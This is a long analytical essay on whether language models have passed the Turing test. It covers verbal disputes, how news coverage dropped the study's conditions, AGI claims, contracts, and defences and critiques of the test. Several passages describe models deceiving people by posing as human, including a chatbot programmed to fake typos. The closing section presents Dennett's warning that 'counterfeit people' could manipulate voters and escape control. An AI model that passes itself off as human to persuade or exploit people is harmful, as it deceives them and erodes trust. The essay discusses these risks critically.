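A dispute is verbal when it exists only because the parties use a word in different senses. David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), begins with an example from the philosopher William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving, so that the tree is always between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "going round" means being north, east, south and then west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then to one side, then behind it. Once people distinguish the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

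Chalmers suggests a method for less clear cases. The parties stop using the disputed term and look for a sentence without it that they still disagree about. This disagreement must be part of the original one, and settling it must lead reasonable people to settle the original too. If they find such a sentence, the dispute is at least partly about facts; otherwise, it is probably verbal. The method doesn't work for terms so basic that no other words can express what is at stake, but "Turing test" is not one of them. Turing did something similar in his 1952 discussion with Braithwaite, when he suggested using the label "Grade A" for machines that passed the test instead of saying that they think.

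The table applies the method to the main claims in the exchange.

| Claim | The same claim without "Turing test" | Do they disagree? |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes: a researcher could pass any reasonable version with modest effort. | With modest effort, a researcher could get ordinary people to mistake a model for a human in a short chat. | Probably not. Bouchard accepts that models can pass a weak, restricted version. |
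| Bouchard: no language model could pass a proper version, even with a lot of resources. | Competent judges with several hours would identify any model of 2025, however much its developers spent. | Unclear. Byrnes accepts that judges could find differences, but not explicitly that money couldn't hide them. |
| Bouchard: the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles would make a model fail. | Judges in 2025 could use these puzzles to tell a model from a person. | No. |
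| Byrnes: passing is not enough for AGI. | A model that people mistake for a human may still lack many human abilities. | No. |
| Bouchard: a proper version has no limits on time or questions. | Before language models, informed people expected judges to ask anything for as long as they liked. | Perhaps, but they could check by reading what people wrote. |
| Byrnes: the argument over definitions is pointless. Bouchard: a false claim of a pass misleads people. | People who hear that claim will overestimate what AI can do, and this is worth preventing. | Apparently. Byrnes did not reply. |

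Most of the disagreement disappears. The rest is about hours of expert questioning and how the public understands a phrase.

An experiment could answer the factual question about expert judges, but that question may not be part of the original dispute in Chalmers's sense. Even if Byrnes became convinced that such judges would catch every model of 2025, he could still say that the models pass the Turing test, because he had already accepted that judges could tell them from people and had called the rest a matter of definition. To change his mind, he would also have to accept that people in 2010 had such judges in mind.

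Chalmers adds that a dispute is verbal only between particular people, and the same sentence can start a factual dispute between others. Kurzweil and Kapor agreed on detailed rules before they bet, so their disagreement about whether a machine will pass by 2029 is a factual one about machines.

A different discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum shows how a purely verbal dispute can end. One participant had tried the online version of the five-minute game and asked each witness, "Hi, how many words are there in this sentence?" The machine answered eight and insisted that it had recounted, while the human correctly answered nine. The participant concluded that AI had not yet passed. Someone else then quoted Turing's forecast about average interrogators and five minutes. The participant agreed that AI must have passed after all, although they had learned nothing new about the machine.

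Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, says the usual response to a merely verbal dispute is to declare it over. Byrnes more or less did that. Bouchard, who had the last word, argued that the definition matters because wrongly saying that language models have passed gives the public a false impression of what the models can do.

Chalmers's account allows this reply. He distinguishes a verbal dispute from a *merely* verbal one, where nothing important depends on the word. People who argue about whether an act counts as "torture" may agree on what happened, but the label can change how a community treats the act. "Passed the Turing test" has much weaker associations, but many people take it to mean that a machine is as intelligent as a human. Byrnes could be right that the definition made no difference to his argument with Bouchard, since Bouchard already accepted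 that AI can change a great deal in seven years. He could still be wrong that it makes no difference to anyone else.

Bouchard suggested saying that language models can pass a "restricted, weak version" of the test but not an unrestricted one, and added that the same was true of much older programs. This wording avoids the argument about which test is the real one, but it could lead people to underestimate current models. ELIZA and GPT-4.5 would both count as having passed a weak version, which hides the large gap between them in the five-minute games. The wording also implies that current models are known to fail the unrestricted test, when nobody has run that test on them.

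## How the choice of definition shapes public claims about AI

Bouchard worried that loose claims of a pass would give people a false impression of AI. One way to check is to follow a single result from its paper to the news coverage. Jones and Bergen first posted their three-party study online in March 2025 as *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. The journal PNAS published it in May 2026 with the title changed to *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*.

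The new title is better because it names the format and implies that there is more than one Turing test. It still leaves out the persona prompt, the length of the games and the fact that the interrogators were laypeople. Near the end of the paper, Jones and Bergen also return to the older wording, writing that "a machine has now passed the Turing test for the first time". Temtsin and colleagues quote this sentence as the study's conclusion.

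The word "standard" is also open to dispute. Jones and Bergen mean the version that most people regard as standard, while Temtsin and colleagues go by Turing's own instructions.

### From the paper to the headline

The abstract of the 2025 preprint mentions five-minute conversations and a prompt to adopt "a humanlike persona". The short summary at the head of the journal version is vaguer, referring to "suitably prompted" models and "short interactions", but it adds a doubt about how well the test measures intelligence.

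UC San Diego issued a press release on the day of publication. It explains at length that the models needed the persona, and it gives both time limits, so the usual complaint that university publicists remove the caveats would be unfair here. Its mistakes are of other kinds:

- It counts ELIZA, a set of hand-written rules from the 1960s, as one of four large language models.
- It states that every model received a persona prompt, although GPT-4o never did.
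- It doesn't mention GPT-5. A reader would assume that GPT-4.5 also passed in the fifteen-minute games, which it never played.
- It describes conversations of five or fifteen minutes as "extended", while the paper's summary calls them short.

The release also announces the first finding that people judged models to be human as often as they did actual humans. It is the first only if two-party tests don't count, because GPT-4o had already matched real people in one.

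Journalists had begun covering the study a year earlier, when only the preprint existed. Popular Science's *ChatGPT passed the Turing Test. Now what?* explains how the researchers adjusted the prompts, but it doesn't give the length of the games. The headline is also misleading because ChatGPT has no persona by default, and GPT-4.5 usually lost without one.

The same Popular Science article quotes Turing's forecast correctly but misreads it. It concludes that the forecast came true because a computer can now "fool people 70% of the time", but Turing expected interrogators to be right 70 per cent of the time. GPT-4.5 did far better than he predicted, yet the article presents its score as the figure he predicted.

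In June 2026, Rao made a more important change in The Week. The article includes the researchers' remark about "the right prompts" and their reference to short interactions, but its opening paragraph uses a definition from The Independent that says the test determines whether a machine can "show the same intelligence as a human being". This is nearly the opposite of what Benjamin Bergen had said in the university's release three weeks earlier. He said that the test was increasingly measuring humanlikeness, and that the models had won by making mistakes as a person would, not by showing the kind of intelligence he thought Turing had imagined.

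*Study Shows AI Can Pass The Turing Test More Reliably Than Humans* (Bradley, 2026) has the boldest headline of the articles but is also the most careful. Bradley describes the five-minute limit and the young, introverted persona, and warns that the results have "limited applicability to real-world scenarios". Bradley worked from the preprint, so the article omits the fifteen-minute games, which would have answered one obvious objection.

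The table shows which conditions appear in the text of each account, leaving the headlines aside.

| Account | Persona prompt | Length of games | Interrogators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint abstract (2025) | "Humanlike persona" | 5 minutes | Participants from two populations |
| Journal summary (2026) | "Suitably prompted" | "Short interactions" | "Participants" |
| UC San Diego | Explained in detail | 5 and 15 minutes | Students and online participants |
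| Popular Science | Describes adjustments to the prompt | Not given | "Participants" |
| Bradley | Young, introverted, always online | 5 minutes | "A human judge" |

Of the three conditions, the coverage mentions the persona most often, perhaps because it makes a good story. The easiest to miss is that the judges were not experts, since "participants" could be anyone. None of the headlines includes any of the three conditions, and many people read only the headline.

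People now also apply the phrase "Turing test" to contests that Turing's rules would exclude. In October 2026 the American company Tavus announced that its Griffin-Lite model was the first to pass a "video Turing test". 上观新闻's *AI首次通过"视频图灵测试"，半数人被骗* (2026), a report from a Shanghai news site, describes one-minute video calls with 54 people. Of these, 26 (48 per cent) took the model for a real person, compared with 2.4 per cent for the company's previous system.

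That is a striking improvement, but the score is hard to interpret without a matching figure for real callers.

### From a pass to human-level intelligence

Some researchers go further and cite the test in arguments that AGI already exists. The best-known example from 2026 is the *Nature* comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), which is subtitled "The evidence is clear". All four writers work at UC San Diego, and one is the linguist Leon Bergen, not the Benjamin Bergen who ran the Turing test experiments.

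Erika Johnson set out their argument for the university. They define general intelligence as breadth across areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, combined with strong performance within each. They don't require perfection, mastery of everything or a humanlike way of thinking, because no individual person is perfect or universal. Then they sort the evidence into three tiers:

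1. The "Turing-test level" consists of basic literacy and adequate conversation.
2. The expert level includes gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields.
3. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They think leading language models have reached the first two levels. They also think it would be unfair to demand the third of a machine, since few humans reach it.

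The name of the first tier is confusing because the tier describes the kind of ability people associate with the Turing test but leaves out the imitation the test requires. A chatbot that admits to being a chatbot can hold an adequate conversation, but it would lose every game in which it had to pass as human.

Little of the argument depends on a pass, since most of its support comes from the second tier. Even if GPT-4.5 had never passed a proper Turing test, the olympiad medals would still count as evidence. But Johnson begins with Turing's game and declares "that future is here". Johnson then reports that people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73 per cent of the time, "much more often than actual humans", without mentioning the persona or the time limit. A reader could easily conclude that the game result is the main evidence for AGI.

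*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post replying to Chen and colleagues that same month, accepts that AI can do many of the clever things people do and that the best systems aren't confined to one kind of task. But it objects that Chen and colleagues begin with "general intelligence" and slip into writing about "Artificial General Intelligence", as if the two were the same. The difference matters because AGI is also a name for something that companies have promised to build, and people expect much more from that than conversation and exam results.

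In *AI and the human mind*, published in Nature, Vannacci (2026) objects that the comparison treats people and language models as black boxes and judges both by their output. Vannacci argues that the workings of language models are known in outline, because engineers built them to predict text, and that this mechanism is enough to explain what the models do without invoking intelligence. There is no equally complete account of the human mind.

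Vannacci would accept AGI only on evidence that a system's known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour. Such evidence is hard to imagine for a computer program, which always does what its mechanism makes it do. If this standard is right, the rules of the Turing test hardly matter, because no amount of good conversation would be enough. Vannacci therefore disagrees with Chen and colleagues about what kind of evidence counts, and another round of the imitation game would not bring them closer to agreement.

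Gary Marcus thinks this confusion has large economic consequences. *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test*, in Communications of the ACM, reports on an October 2025 meeting at the Royal Society in London that marked 75 years since Turing's paper. Marcus told the audience that society was placing "truly massive bets" on AGI being close. He attributed this "in no small part" to the fact that language models arguably pass the Turing test. He described the models as flawed imitators that exploit the ELIZA effect.

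Marcus gave no evidence for his claim about why people expect AGI soon, beyond the general observation that people form relationships with chatbots. The claim is plausible for members of the public who have read that the test shows "the same intelligence as a human being", but less convincing for experts and investors, who can point to exam results, software and revenue. Chen and colleagues relied mostly on expert-level performance, and even Byrnes didn't treat a pass as proof of AGI. To test the claim, someone would have to ask people who expect AGI soon what changed their minds.

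Several other speakers at the meeting wanted to retire the test. The computer scientist Wendy Hall said that Turing had overestimated human intelligence, because people are so easy to fool. Alan Kay, a pioneer of personal computing, suggested that papers should have a half-life and that Turing's should have a short one.

Retiring the Turing Test would not keep its name out of headlines, though. Careless claims might even become more common if the researchers who know the rules stopped running experiments and left companies to use the name to promote their products.

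### Forecasts and contracts

Using the wrong definition of the Turing test usually has no consequences in conversation, but in a forecasting question the definition determines whose prediction was right. The prediction site Metaculus opened two questions in 2020 about when general AI would arrive, and both made a Turing test one of several conditions.

The easier question was about "weakly general" AI. A single system had to pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Prize's silver medal, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and learn the old video game Montezuma's Revenge. For the harder question, the system had to pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges tried to expose the machine and could exchange pictures and sound as well as text. It also had to assemble a model car from instructions,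 answer exam questions in many subjects, and write computer programs.

The typical answers to such questions are forecasts of whether a machine will meet these particular conditions, though people often quote them as forecasts of AGI. A system could do a scientist's job and still not count because nobody had organised the two-hour test. Passing that test alone would not be enough to count either.

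The silver medal is also an awkward standard. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 fooled at least half their judges, as the medal required, but in shorter games than some Loebner contests used. The contest no longer runs, so no system can now meet the standard by winning the medal. Whoever resolves the question has to decide whether the experiments were close enough, and a strict reading could put the arrival of "weakly general" AI years later than a lenient one.

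The choice of definition matters more when a contract depends on it. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that a properly run Turing test could help decide whether a system is AGI in commercial and legal disputes. Their example is the $13 billion agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, and they write that the two companies have yet to agree on what AGI means.

The technology news site The Information reported in December 2024 that Microsoft and OpenAI had earlier defined AGI as achieved once OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. According to Johnson, Chen and colleagues criticize this habit of measuring intelligence by profitability. In October 2025 the companies announced new terms, under which an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. The new terms also let Microsoft keep its rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032,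 including models developed after such a declaration, so whether OpenAI declared AGI mattered less than before.

Neither arrangement, as the companies or the press described it, relied on a Turing test, though the panel's members could still consider one. The panel replaced an argument about the definition with a procedure for deciding, a common solution when the parties to a contract can't agree on what a word means.

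A contract clause that required a model to pass the Turing test could easily lead to a lawsuit, because the parties could disagree about how to run the test. LLaMa's score, for example, depended heavily on whether the judges were students or online participants. A company that gained from a declaration of AGI would choose the online participants and spend months on the prompt, while the other side would ask for expert judges and no time limit.

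The parties could avoid this by writing out every rule in advance, as Kurzweil and Kapor did for a much smaller sum. The result would be clear, but it would show only that a system had met that contract's definition. Temtsin and colleagues have a stronger case when they recommend the test as a warning sign that a chatbot can deceive people, because the game directly measures deception.

### Speaking of machines that think

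Turing also predicted that people would come to speak of machines thinking. Rapaport splits this into two predictions, one about the use of words and one about educated opinion, and judges them separately.

He argues that in 1950 "machines can think" was close to a contradiction in terms. A major American dictionary of 1958 still described machines as unintelligent by definition. But the meaning of a word can widen. "Computer" once meant a person who did calculations, and when Turing wrote his paper he had to distinguish "human computers" from "digital computers". "Think" could change in the same way, from something people do to something that people and machines do differently.

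Rapaport also allows that people may simply stop caring whether the word is accurate. People call a phone a "smartphone" without believing that it is smart. If they say that a chatbot is "thinking" in this sense, Turing correctly predicted how they would talk, but they haven't changed their minds about machines.

In discussing educated opinion, Rapaport distinguishes two meanings of "AI". The public, and even many researchers, use it to mean the systems people now talk to every day, and AI in this sense has succeeded. The older meaning is the scientific attempt to find out how much of human cognition a computer can carry out. Rapaport thinks this project has succeeded only in part, though he sees no scientific reason why it must fail. He concludes that educated opinion is "at the very least, divided".

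This seems right, and the reception of Chen and colleagues' Nature comment supports it. Critics publicly contradicted it within the month. However, Chen and colleagues had claimed human-level intelligence, which is more than thinking. Someone could reject their conclusion and still say that a language model thinks, in the way people say a dog thinks.

Rapaport offers no survey data, though a poll is a good way to check a forecast about how people talk, even if it may be a poor way to define "think". Most existing surveys measure something slightly different. In a January 2025 Elon University survey, about half of the American adults who used language models said the models were smarter than they were. This suggests that many people are comfortable applying words like "smart" to machines, though it doesn't show that they think a machine has a mind. A person can call a chess program smarter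 than themselves and mean only that it plays chess better.

A better survey would ask people whether machines can think, and whether they would expect to be contradicted for saying that machines can. The second question is closer to what Turing predicted. The survey would need to be repeated, because answers may change as quickly as the technology does.

### Reporting a result with its conditions

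Journalists and researchers could prevent much of the confusion by describing what happened before mentioning the Turing test. Readers need to know the model, its instructions, the length and format of the games, who the judges were, and the score. It also helps to include the same model's score under different instructions, so readers can see how much the result depended on the prompt.

Even a headline has room for the most important conditions: "AI told to act like a teenager beats real people in five-minute chats". The first sentence of the article could then supply the rest:

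Students and online participants, rather than experts, held five-minute text conversations with GPT-4.5 and a real person, then decided which was human. They chose GPT-4.5 in 73 per cent of 254 games when researchers had told it to play an introverted 19-year-old, and in 36 per cent of 141 games without that instruction.

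## Why the verdict tells little about what an AI system can do

Even when a news report gives every condition of the test, readers must still work out what a pass implies about the machine. For decades, many people expected a pass to imply a great deal. Turing thought that questions and answers could cover "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour", and Dennett concluded that a machine would need a very wide range of abilities to pass a test with such questions.

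### What people expected a pass to bring

In *Peeking behind the screen* (2000), the cognitive scientist Robert French took this idea further. He argued that no computer could pass a rigorous test unless it had experienced the world as people do. Judges could ask "subcognitive" questions, which draw on associations that people build up over a lifetime without noticing. For example, a judge might ask whether a made-up word would suit a perfume better than a tractor. French thought such questions could even reveal physical differences between the witnesses.

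Others expected a pass to change history. The writer Brian Christian, whom Jones and Bergen quote, thought the year computers first passed would be a "historic, epochal one". According to Salon's *Artificial stupidity* (2003), Hugh Loebner took up AI because he hoped machines would one day do all the work and leave people free to play.

Kurzweil, in *Passing the Turing Test*, an essay from his 1990 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, was more cautious. He expected computers to match people first in narrow areas such as chess and medical diagnosis, and then in so many that people would rely on them for skilled work. He predicted that a disputed pass would follow, and then, between 2020 and 2070, a pass that no reasonable person in the field would question. He wrote a mock news story about the disputed pass, in which Marvin Minsky complains that the judge knew too little about AI and had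 too little time.

Critics made much the same complaints in 2025, but the order of Kurzweil's stages matters more than how accurate his joke was. If people already rely on computers for skilled work before any machine passes the test, they don't need a pass as evidence that computers can do that work.

### Scores and ability

If the test measured general ability, more capable systems would usually score higher, and a system's score would stay about the same unless its abilities changed. Neither held in the five-minute games. GPT-4o, which can write software and translate between languages, did no better than ELIZA, which can only match keywords. The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without adding to its knowledge of mathematics or history. If anything, the short, casual replies showed less of that knowledge.

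Pantsar (2025), in *Intelligence is not deception*, distinguishes two mistakes that a test of intelligence can make: false positives, which attribute intelligence to a system that lacks it, and false negatives, which miss intelligence that a system has. Pantsar thinks Turing worried mainly about false negatives, because critics such as Jefferson were sure that machines could not think. As a measure of intelligence, the win rate gives a false negative for GPT-4o and a false positive each time ELIZA wins.

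Jones and Bergen reply that although a model may fail for superficial reasons, it can't succeed by superficial tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than the real person in at least half of its games. They are right that a high score requires some ability. ELIZA could not have followed the persona prompt, and LLaMa did worse with it than GPT-4.5 did. But the abilities are mostly fluent conversation and playing a part, which anyone can check by talking to the model. A pass is much weaker evidence that the model can prepare a tax return, since interrogators rarely tested knowledge or reasoning.

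Jones and Bergen, who see the Turing test as a test of human-likeness, suggest that in 1950 a lack of intelligence seemed the main thing that would give a machine away. That would explain why Turing's sample questions were about poetry, chess and arithmetic. Computers are now good at such things, so a correct answer no longer marks a witness as human.

The experiments did reveal one weakness in the models, which failed to work out how to seem human without a persona. Jones and Bergen conclude that even very capable models could not easily do this without explicit instructions. This useful finding comes from comparing the results of the two prompts, not from the verdict that GPT-4.5 passed.

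### A goal that few researchers pursued

Hayes and Ford argued in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, a 1995 paper at a major AI conference, that passing the test was not a sensible goal for the field. They acknowledged that some pioneers had adopted it as a long-range aim, and that a 1993 textbook defined AI as the attempt to build a system that could reliably pass. But they thought few people would still take seriously a researcher who announced it as an immediate goal.

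Hayes and Ford objected that the test's design treats finding no difference as success, a mistake that psychology students learn early to avoid. They also complained that the test can't measure partial progress, since a man pretending to be a woman would almost always lose if a tenth of what he said seemed unfeminine. *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley* makes the same complaint. It is fair for a single game, but later experiments produced win rates that do show degrees of success. Those rates measure how humanlike a system seems, so they are little help to a researcher who wants to improve a model's reasoning.

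Hayes and Ford objected even more to what the game rewards. A machine in a three-party test has to convince the judge that its human competitor is the machine. It must constantly manage the impression it makes and hide any talent that people lack. One Loebner Prize winner was programmed to mistype a word sometimes, then backspace and correct it at human speed. Hayes and Ford concluded that the test calls for "an artificial con artist". Some judges in the same contest took a woman for a machine because she wrote long, informative paragraphs.

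They compared AI with the history of flight. Early inventors copied feathers, beaks and flapping wings, which made sense when nobody knew how birds flew. Progress came when engineers set practical goals and stopped trying to imitate nature. The Wright brothers tackled lift, power and stability as separate problems. Experiments with artificial wings led to the idea of the aerofoil, and only then could people recognise one in a gull's wing. Aeroplanes now fly faster than any bird but can't land on a branch, so they would fail a Turing test for flight, though that doesn't make them less useful to airlines.

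The comparison has only partly held up. Hayes and Ford suspected that human conversation might always be beyond computers, but language models learned it from human writing, so imitation contributed far more to progress than they expected. But AI companies mostly used imitation to build useful assistants, which they then trained to behave in ways that people don't. Hayes and Ford had predicted that a "truly human-like program would be nearly useless", and much of the value of current models does come from speed and breadth that they would have to hide to pass as human.

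They also believed that the test had damaged AI's reputation. In 1994 a writer in *The Atlantic* called traditional AI "a backwater at best" and noted that nobody had written a program that could converse convincingly. Yet engineers were already putting AI techniques into cameras, photocopiers and cars. Computers could do useful things even though they failed at conversation, and for much the same reason, success at conversation is a poor guide to what they can do now.

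Minsky attacked the Loebner Prize in the same year that Hayes and Ford's paper appeared. Salon recounts that the rules let Loebner revoke the prize if anyone used the contest's name without permission. Minsky hoped someone would break this rule, and he offered $100 to the first person who got Loebner to end what he called an "obnoxious and unproductive annual publicity campaign". Loebner answered that he would stop only when a program won the gold medal. Minsky would then owe the winner $100, so Loebner began listing him as a co-sponsor.

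Minsky was attacking the contest, not Turing's idea. Gonçalves points out that in 1967 Minsky had called Turing's paper "brilliant". Stuart Shieber also criticized the contest in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*. He thought it had no clear purpose and that its design prevented any useful result. Loebner replied that people had discussed the test for decades without trying it, and that weak early entries would encourage others to do better. Salon's reporter suspected that leading researchers mainly resented being shown up, since some had promised to solve AI within a decade. Resentment may partly explain their criticism, but it doesn't answer Shieber's objections.

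Marcus objects to the test itself because he thinks it measures human gullibility. When he asked the chatbot Eugene Goostman whether it read *The New Yorker*, it replied that it had read so many books that it couldn't remember which. Marcus thinks such canned evasions contributed nothing of lasting value to AI, though the chatbot's developer expected its 2014 victory to go down in history. He makes a similar point about GPT-4.5 and its persona.

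The interrogators had to reject one of two witnesses and had the wrong idea of how AI writes, so "gullibility" is not quite the right word. Marcus's judgement that the systems of early 2025 lacked reasoning and planning is also out of date, as the puzzle scores of late 2026 show. His main point still holds, though, because people learned about that progress from the puzzles and not from a Turing test.

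Marcus would prefer a "comprehension challenge", in which a machine follows a television series and answers questions about it, such as which characters are lying to each other. Such a test would at least measure an ability people might want a machine to have. He estimated that a careful version would cost $25 million to $50 million, and in 2025 he bet that no system would come close to human performance.

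Several speakers at the Royal Society meeting of October 2025 shared his view of the Turing test. According to Communications of the ACM, the philosopher Peter Millican said that ELIZA had undermined the test somewhat by showing that people were much easier to deceive than anyone had expected. Sarah Dillon, a professor at Cambridge, argued that a pass proves only that a machine can imitate some of a person's intellectual operations, which is a fair summary of the experiments. She also called the test irrelevant because language models merely predict sequences of words. That argument goes too far, since it would also make the models' exam results and finished software irrelevant.

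Pantsar observes that virtually every AI textbook discusses the test, yet researchers seemed to agree silently that Goostman's reported pass was unimportant. Their indifference helps explain why a pass changed so little, since few research plans depended on one. It doesn't prove that the test measures nothing, because researchers can neglect a good measure.

### Who needs the verdict?

People can disagree about the verdict while agreeing about what the machines can do, as Byrnes and Bouchard mostly did. Neither thought a pass would establish AGI. Gonçalves and Marcus, by contrast, both accept that machines can now pass in some sense, but only Gonçalves thinks this matters much for science.

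Decision theorists have a way to calculate how much an answer is worth to someone who has to act. The value of information is the expected result of the best choice after learning a fact, minus the expected result of the best choice without it. Nobody knows the answer in advance, so the first part is an average over the possible answers, weighted by how likely each one is. If *v* stands for the possible verdicts and *c* for the available choices, the formula is:

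Value = Σ P(*v*) × max over *c* of E[result | *c*, *v*] − max over *c* of E[result | *c*]

Suppose an insurance company is deciding whether to let a model answer routine emails, with a label telling customers that it is an AI. If the model is good enough, the company gains £100,000 a year. If not, its mistakes cost £200,000. If the company doesn't use the model, it gains nothing. After testing the model on 2,000 old emails, the company thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the model is good enough. The expected gain from using it is £70,000 (0.9 × £100,000 − 0.1 × £200,000).

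Someone then offers to tell the company whether the model has passed a Turing test, and the company considers a pass and a fail equally likely. It has probably learned everything relevant from the email trial already, but suppose the verdict still shifts its estimate slightly, to 92 per cent after a pass or 88 per cent after a fail. The company would use the model either way, so the verdict is worth nothing to it. The company's expected gain would be £76,000 after a pass or £64,000 after a fail, which averages £70,000, the same as before.

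Suppose instead that the company has not run the email trial and puts the chance that the model is good enough at only 60 per cent. At that level, using the model would lose the company £20,000 on average. Suppose also that a pass would raise the estimate to 70 per cent and a fail would lower it to 50.

| Company | Verdict | Chance the model is good enough | Best choice | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
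| With an email trial | Unknown | 90% | Use it | £70,000 |
| With an email trial | Pass | 92% | Use it | £76,000 |
| With an email trial | Fail | 88% | Use it | £64,000 |
| Without a trial | Unknown | 60% | Don't use it | £0 |
| Without a trial | Pass | 70% | Use it | £10,000 |
| Without a trial | Fail | 50% | Don't use it | £0 |

The verdict is now worth £5,000, because there is a 50 per cent chance of a pass, which would change the company's mind and lead to an expected gain of £10,000. A trial on the company's own emails would be a much better purchase. If it settled the question completely, it would be worth £60,000, because the company would have a 60 per cent chance of gaining £100,000 and no risk of a loss.

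These figures are invented, and the ten-percentage-point shift is probably too large. A fail in particular is very weak evidence of what work a model can do, since even GPT-4o failed badly.

A Turing test would be more informative for a company whose product has to seem human, such as a studio making a detective game in which players try to spot the computer-controlled characters. Running the test with similar players would try out the product directly. Mike Sexton of the American think tank Third Way regards a pass as a milestone for a related reason. His *AI Passed the Turing Test. What Does That Mean?* (2025) describes the test as measuring whether an AI can replace a human in some setting without another human noticing. That ability has consequences whether or not the AI is good at anything else.

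### Gonçalves's defence

The Turing test can be valuable as a thought experiment, a research goal or a measurement, and a defence of it in one role may not support it in another. Gonçalves gave the fullest recent defence, replying to six common criticisms a month after the Royal Society meeting. He traces most of them to Joseph Weizenbaum's reading of the test.

| Criticism | Gonçalves's reply | Role it defends |
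|---|---|---|
| The test encourages deception. | Turing asked whether a machine could learn to play, and excluded machines built specially to win. | Thought experiment |
| People are too easy to fool. | Turing knew this by 1948, and he chose ordinary judges partly so that a pass would mark a change in public opinion. | Thought experiment |
| It is a poor benchmark. | Minsky and John McCarthy, another founder of AI, used it to define the problem of AI and never considered running it. | Thought experiment and research goal |
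| Turing's paper is unserious or contradictory. | Turing used irony as a method, and designed the versions of the game as concessions to his critics. | Thought experiment |
| Imitation is a harmful goal. | Machines were imitating and replacing skilled workers long before Turing, for economic reasons. | Research goal |
| A pass teaches nothing about AI. | It has produced at least two scientific discoveries. | Research goal |

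Gonçalves makes a good case that Turing and Weizenbaum had different aims. In 1962 Weizenbaum published an article on how to make a computer *appear* intelligent, and by 1966 his program ELIZA could produce that illusion. Turing wanted a machine that could learn language, which was a far bigger project. He expected it to take fifty years, and it took more than seventy.

Gonçalves also answers Hayes and Ford's complaint that the test is biased towards human conversation. The philosopher Karl Popper held that an opponent should be able to accept the simplifications in a thought experiment, and Gonçalves thinks Turing followed this rule when he replaced chess with conversation. Judged this way, the test has done well. Turing described in advance what would refute the claim that machines could never master language, and today's chatbots have refuted it, whichever pass mark is used.

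The dispute about imitation as a goal is harder to settle. Some economists want AI to "augment" workers rather than replace them, and they blame Turing for giving researchers the wrong goal. Gonçalves replies that nineteenth-century knitting frames already made fabric that ordinary buyers could not tell from handmade cloth. A frame arguably augmented its operator, but it also put several other people out of work. He adds that in an Amazon warehouse, it isn't clear whether the machines augment the workers or the reverse.

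This shows that the distinction is hard to draw and that Turing did not invent automation, but not that imitation is a good goal. French (2012), in *Moving beyond the Turing Test*, argued that computers should interact with people and not imitate them, although a decade earlier he had done much to show how demanding the test could be. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from the Cambridge research centre CHIA, summarised an article in *Science* that proposes asking instead whether a system's mix of strengths and weaknesses suits its role, whether working with it empowers people or makes them lose skills, and whether society benefits overall. These questions are harder to answer than whether a judge can spot the machine, but the answers would be more useful to anyone deciding how to use an AI system.

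Gonçalves's claim about discoveries is the most relevant to today's models. He argues that machine learning systems improve in characteristic ways once they exceed certain amounts of data and computing power, much as Turing conjectured in 1950. He also argues that machines can master language from patterns of use, without rules written by hand. He asks who would have said, before this happened, that learning and using language required no intelligence. People who now call this ability mere prediction may be showing the AI effect.

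These are important discoveries, but they came from building and studying language models, and researchers could have made both even if nobody had ever run a Turing test. They support Turing's choice of language as a worthwhile research goal, but they don't make the verdict on a particular model more informative.

### Open-ended questions as a measurement

Jones and Bergen defend the Turing test as a complement to AI benchmarks. Most benchmarks are fixed sets of narrow tasks, so a high score may reflect memorised answers or shortcuts. In a Turing test, different interrogators ask whatever they like and can follow up when an answer looks weak.

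This is a real advantage, but only if interrogators use it, and most of them made small talk instead. An examiner could also question a machine freely without asking it to pretend to be human. Diane Proudfoot, whom Pantsar quotes, asked why Turing based his criterion on deception when he could have given the machine a series of tasks. Hiding the machine's identity has one benefit, since a judge who knows that an answer came from a machine may mark it down. But removing the names from the answers would be enough to prevent this, as in anonymous exam marking.

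The most ambitious attempt to turn the game into a measurement has AI systems imitate and judge one another. Mitropolsky and colleagues ran 2,160 of these games without writing any questions. Longer games helped only good judges. When Gemini 3.1 Pro imitated Claude Opus 4.6, Claude caught it 40 per cent of the time after one turn and 90 per cent after three or more, but extra turns did not help a much weaker model.

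The overall ranking differed from one published index of AI ability only in the order of two neighbouring pairs. This is the best evidence so far that imitation games can track ability, but half of each model's score came from how well it judged, and a normal Turing test doesn't measure how well the machine judges. The models' scores for imitation alone matched the index less closely. DeepSeek V3.2, sixth on the index, fooled its judges 75 per cent of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was first, fooled them 73 per cent of the time.

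The method could be useful for new kinds of agent that have no benchmarks yet, but it would need some adjustment because its results were not always consistent. Under the strictest pass mark, when model A could pass as model B and B could pass as model C, A could also pass as C in just under 60 per cent of cases.

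## What changes when a machine can pass as a person

A company choosing an AI system can ignore the Turing test and try the system on the company's own work. But someone chatting with a stranger online may not know whether the stranger is an AI system. If they believe it is a person, they may confide in it, be persuaded by it or send it money, whether or not passing as a person shows that it is intelligent.

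This is the most serious objection to the view that it matters little whether machines pass the test. But it is a reason to care about the ability to pass as human, and a formal test measures that ability in conditions that rarely occur elsewhere.

### Counterfeit people

Dennett made the best-known version of this objection in a May 2023 essay in *The Atlantic*. He compared AI systems that pose as human to counterfeit money and called them "the most dangerous artifacts in human history". *Dennett on AI*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes the essay at length.

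He expected counterfeit people to do enormous damage to trust, even if people learned reliable ways to expose them. He also argued that democracy depends on informed consent. Companies and governments could use counterfeit people to exploit voters' fears and talk them into policies that made them easier to manipulate, or voters might stop paying attention. These systems can also reproduce, unlike nuclear bombs, so people might lose control of them. His argument applies even if the machines can't think.

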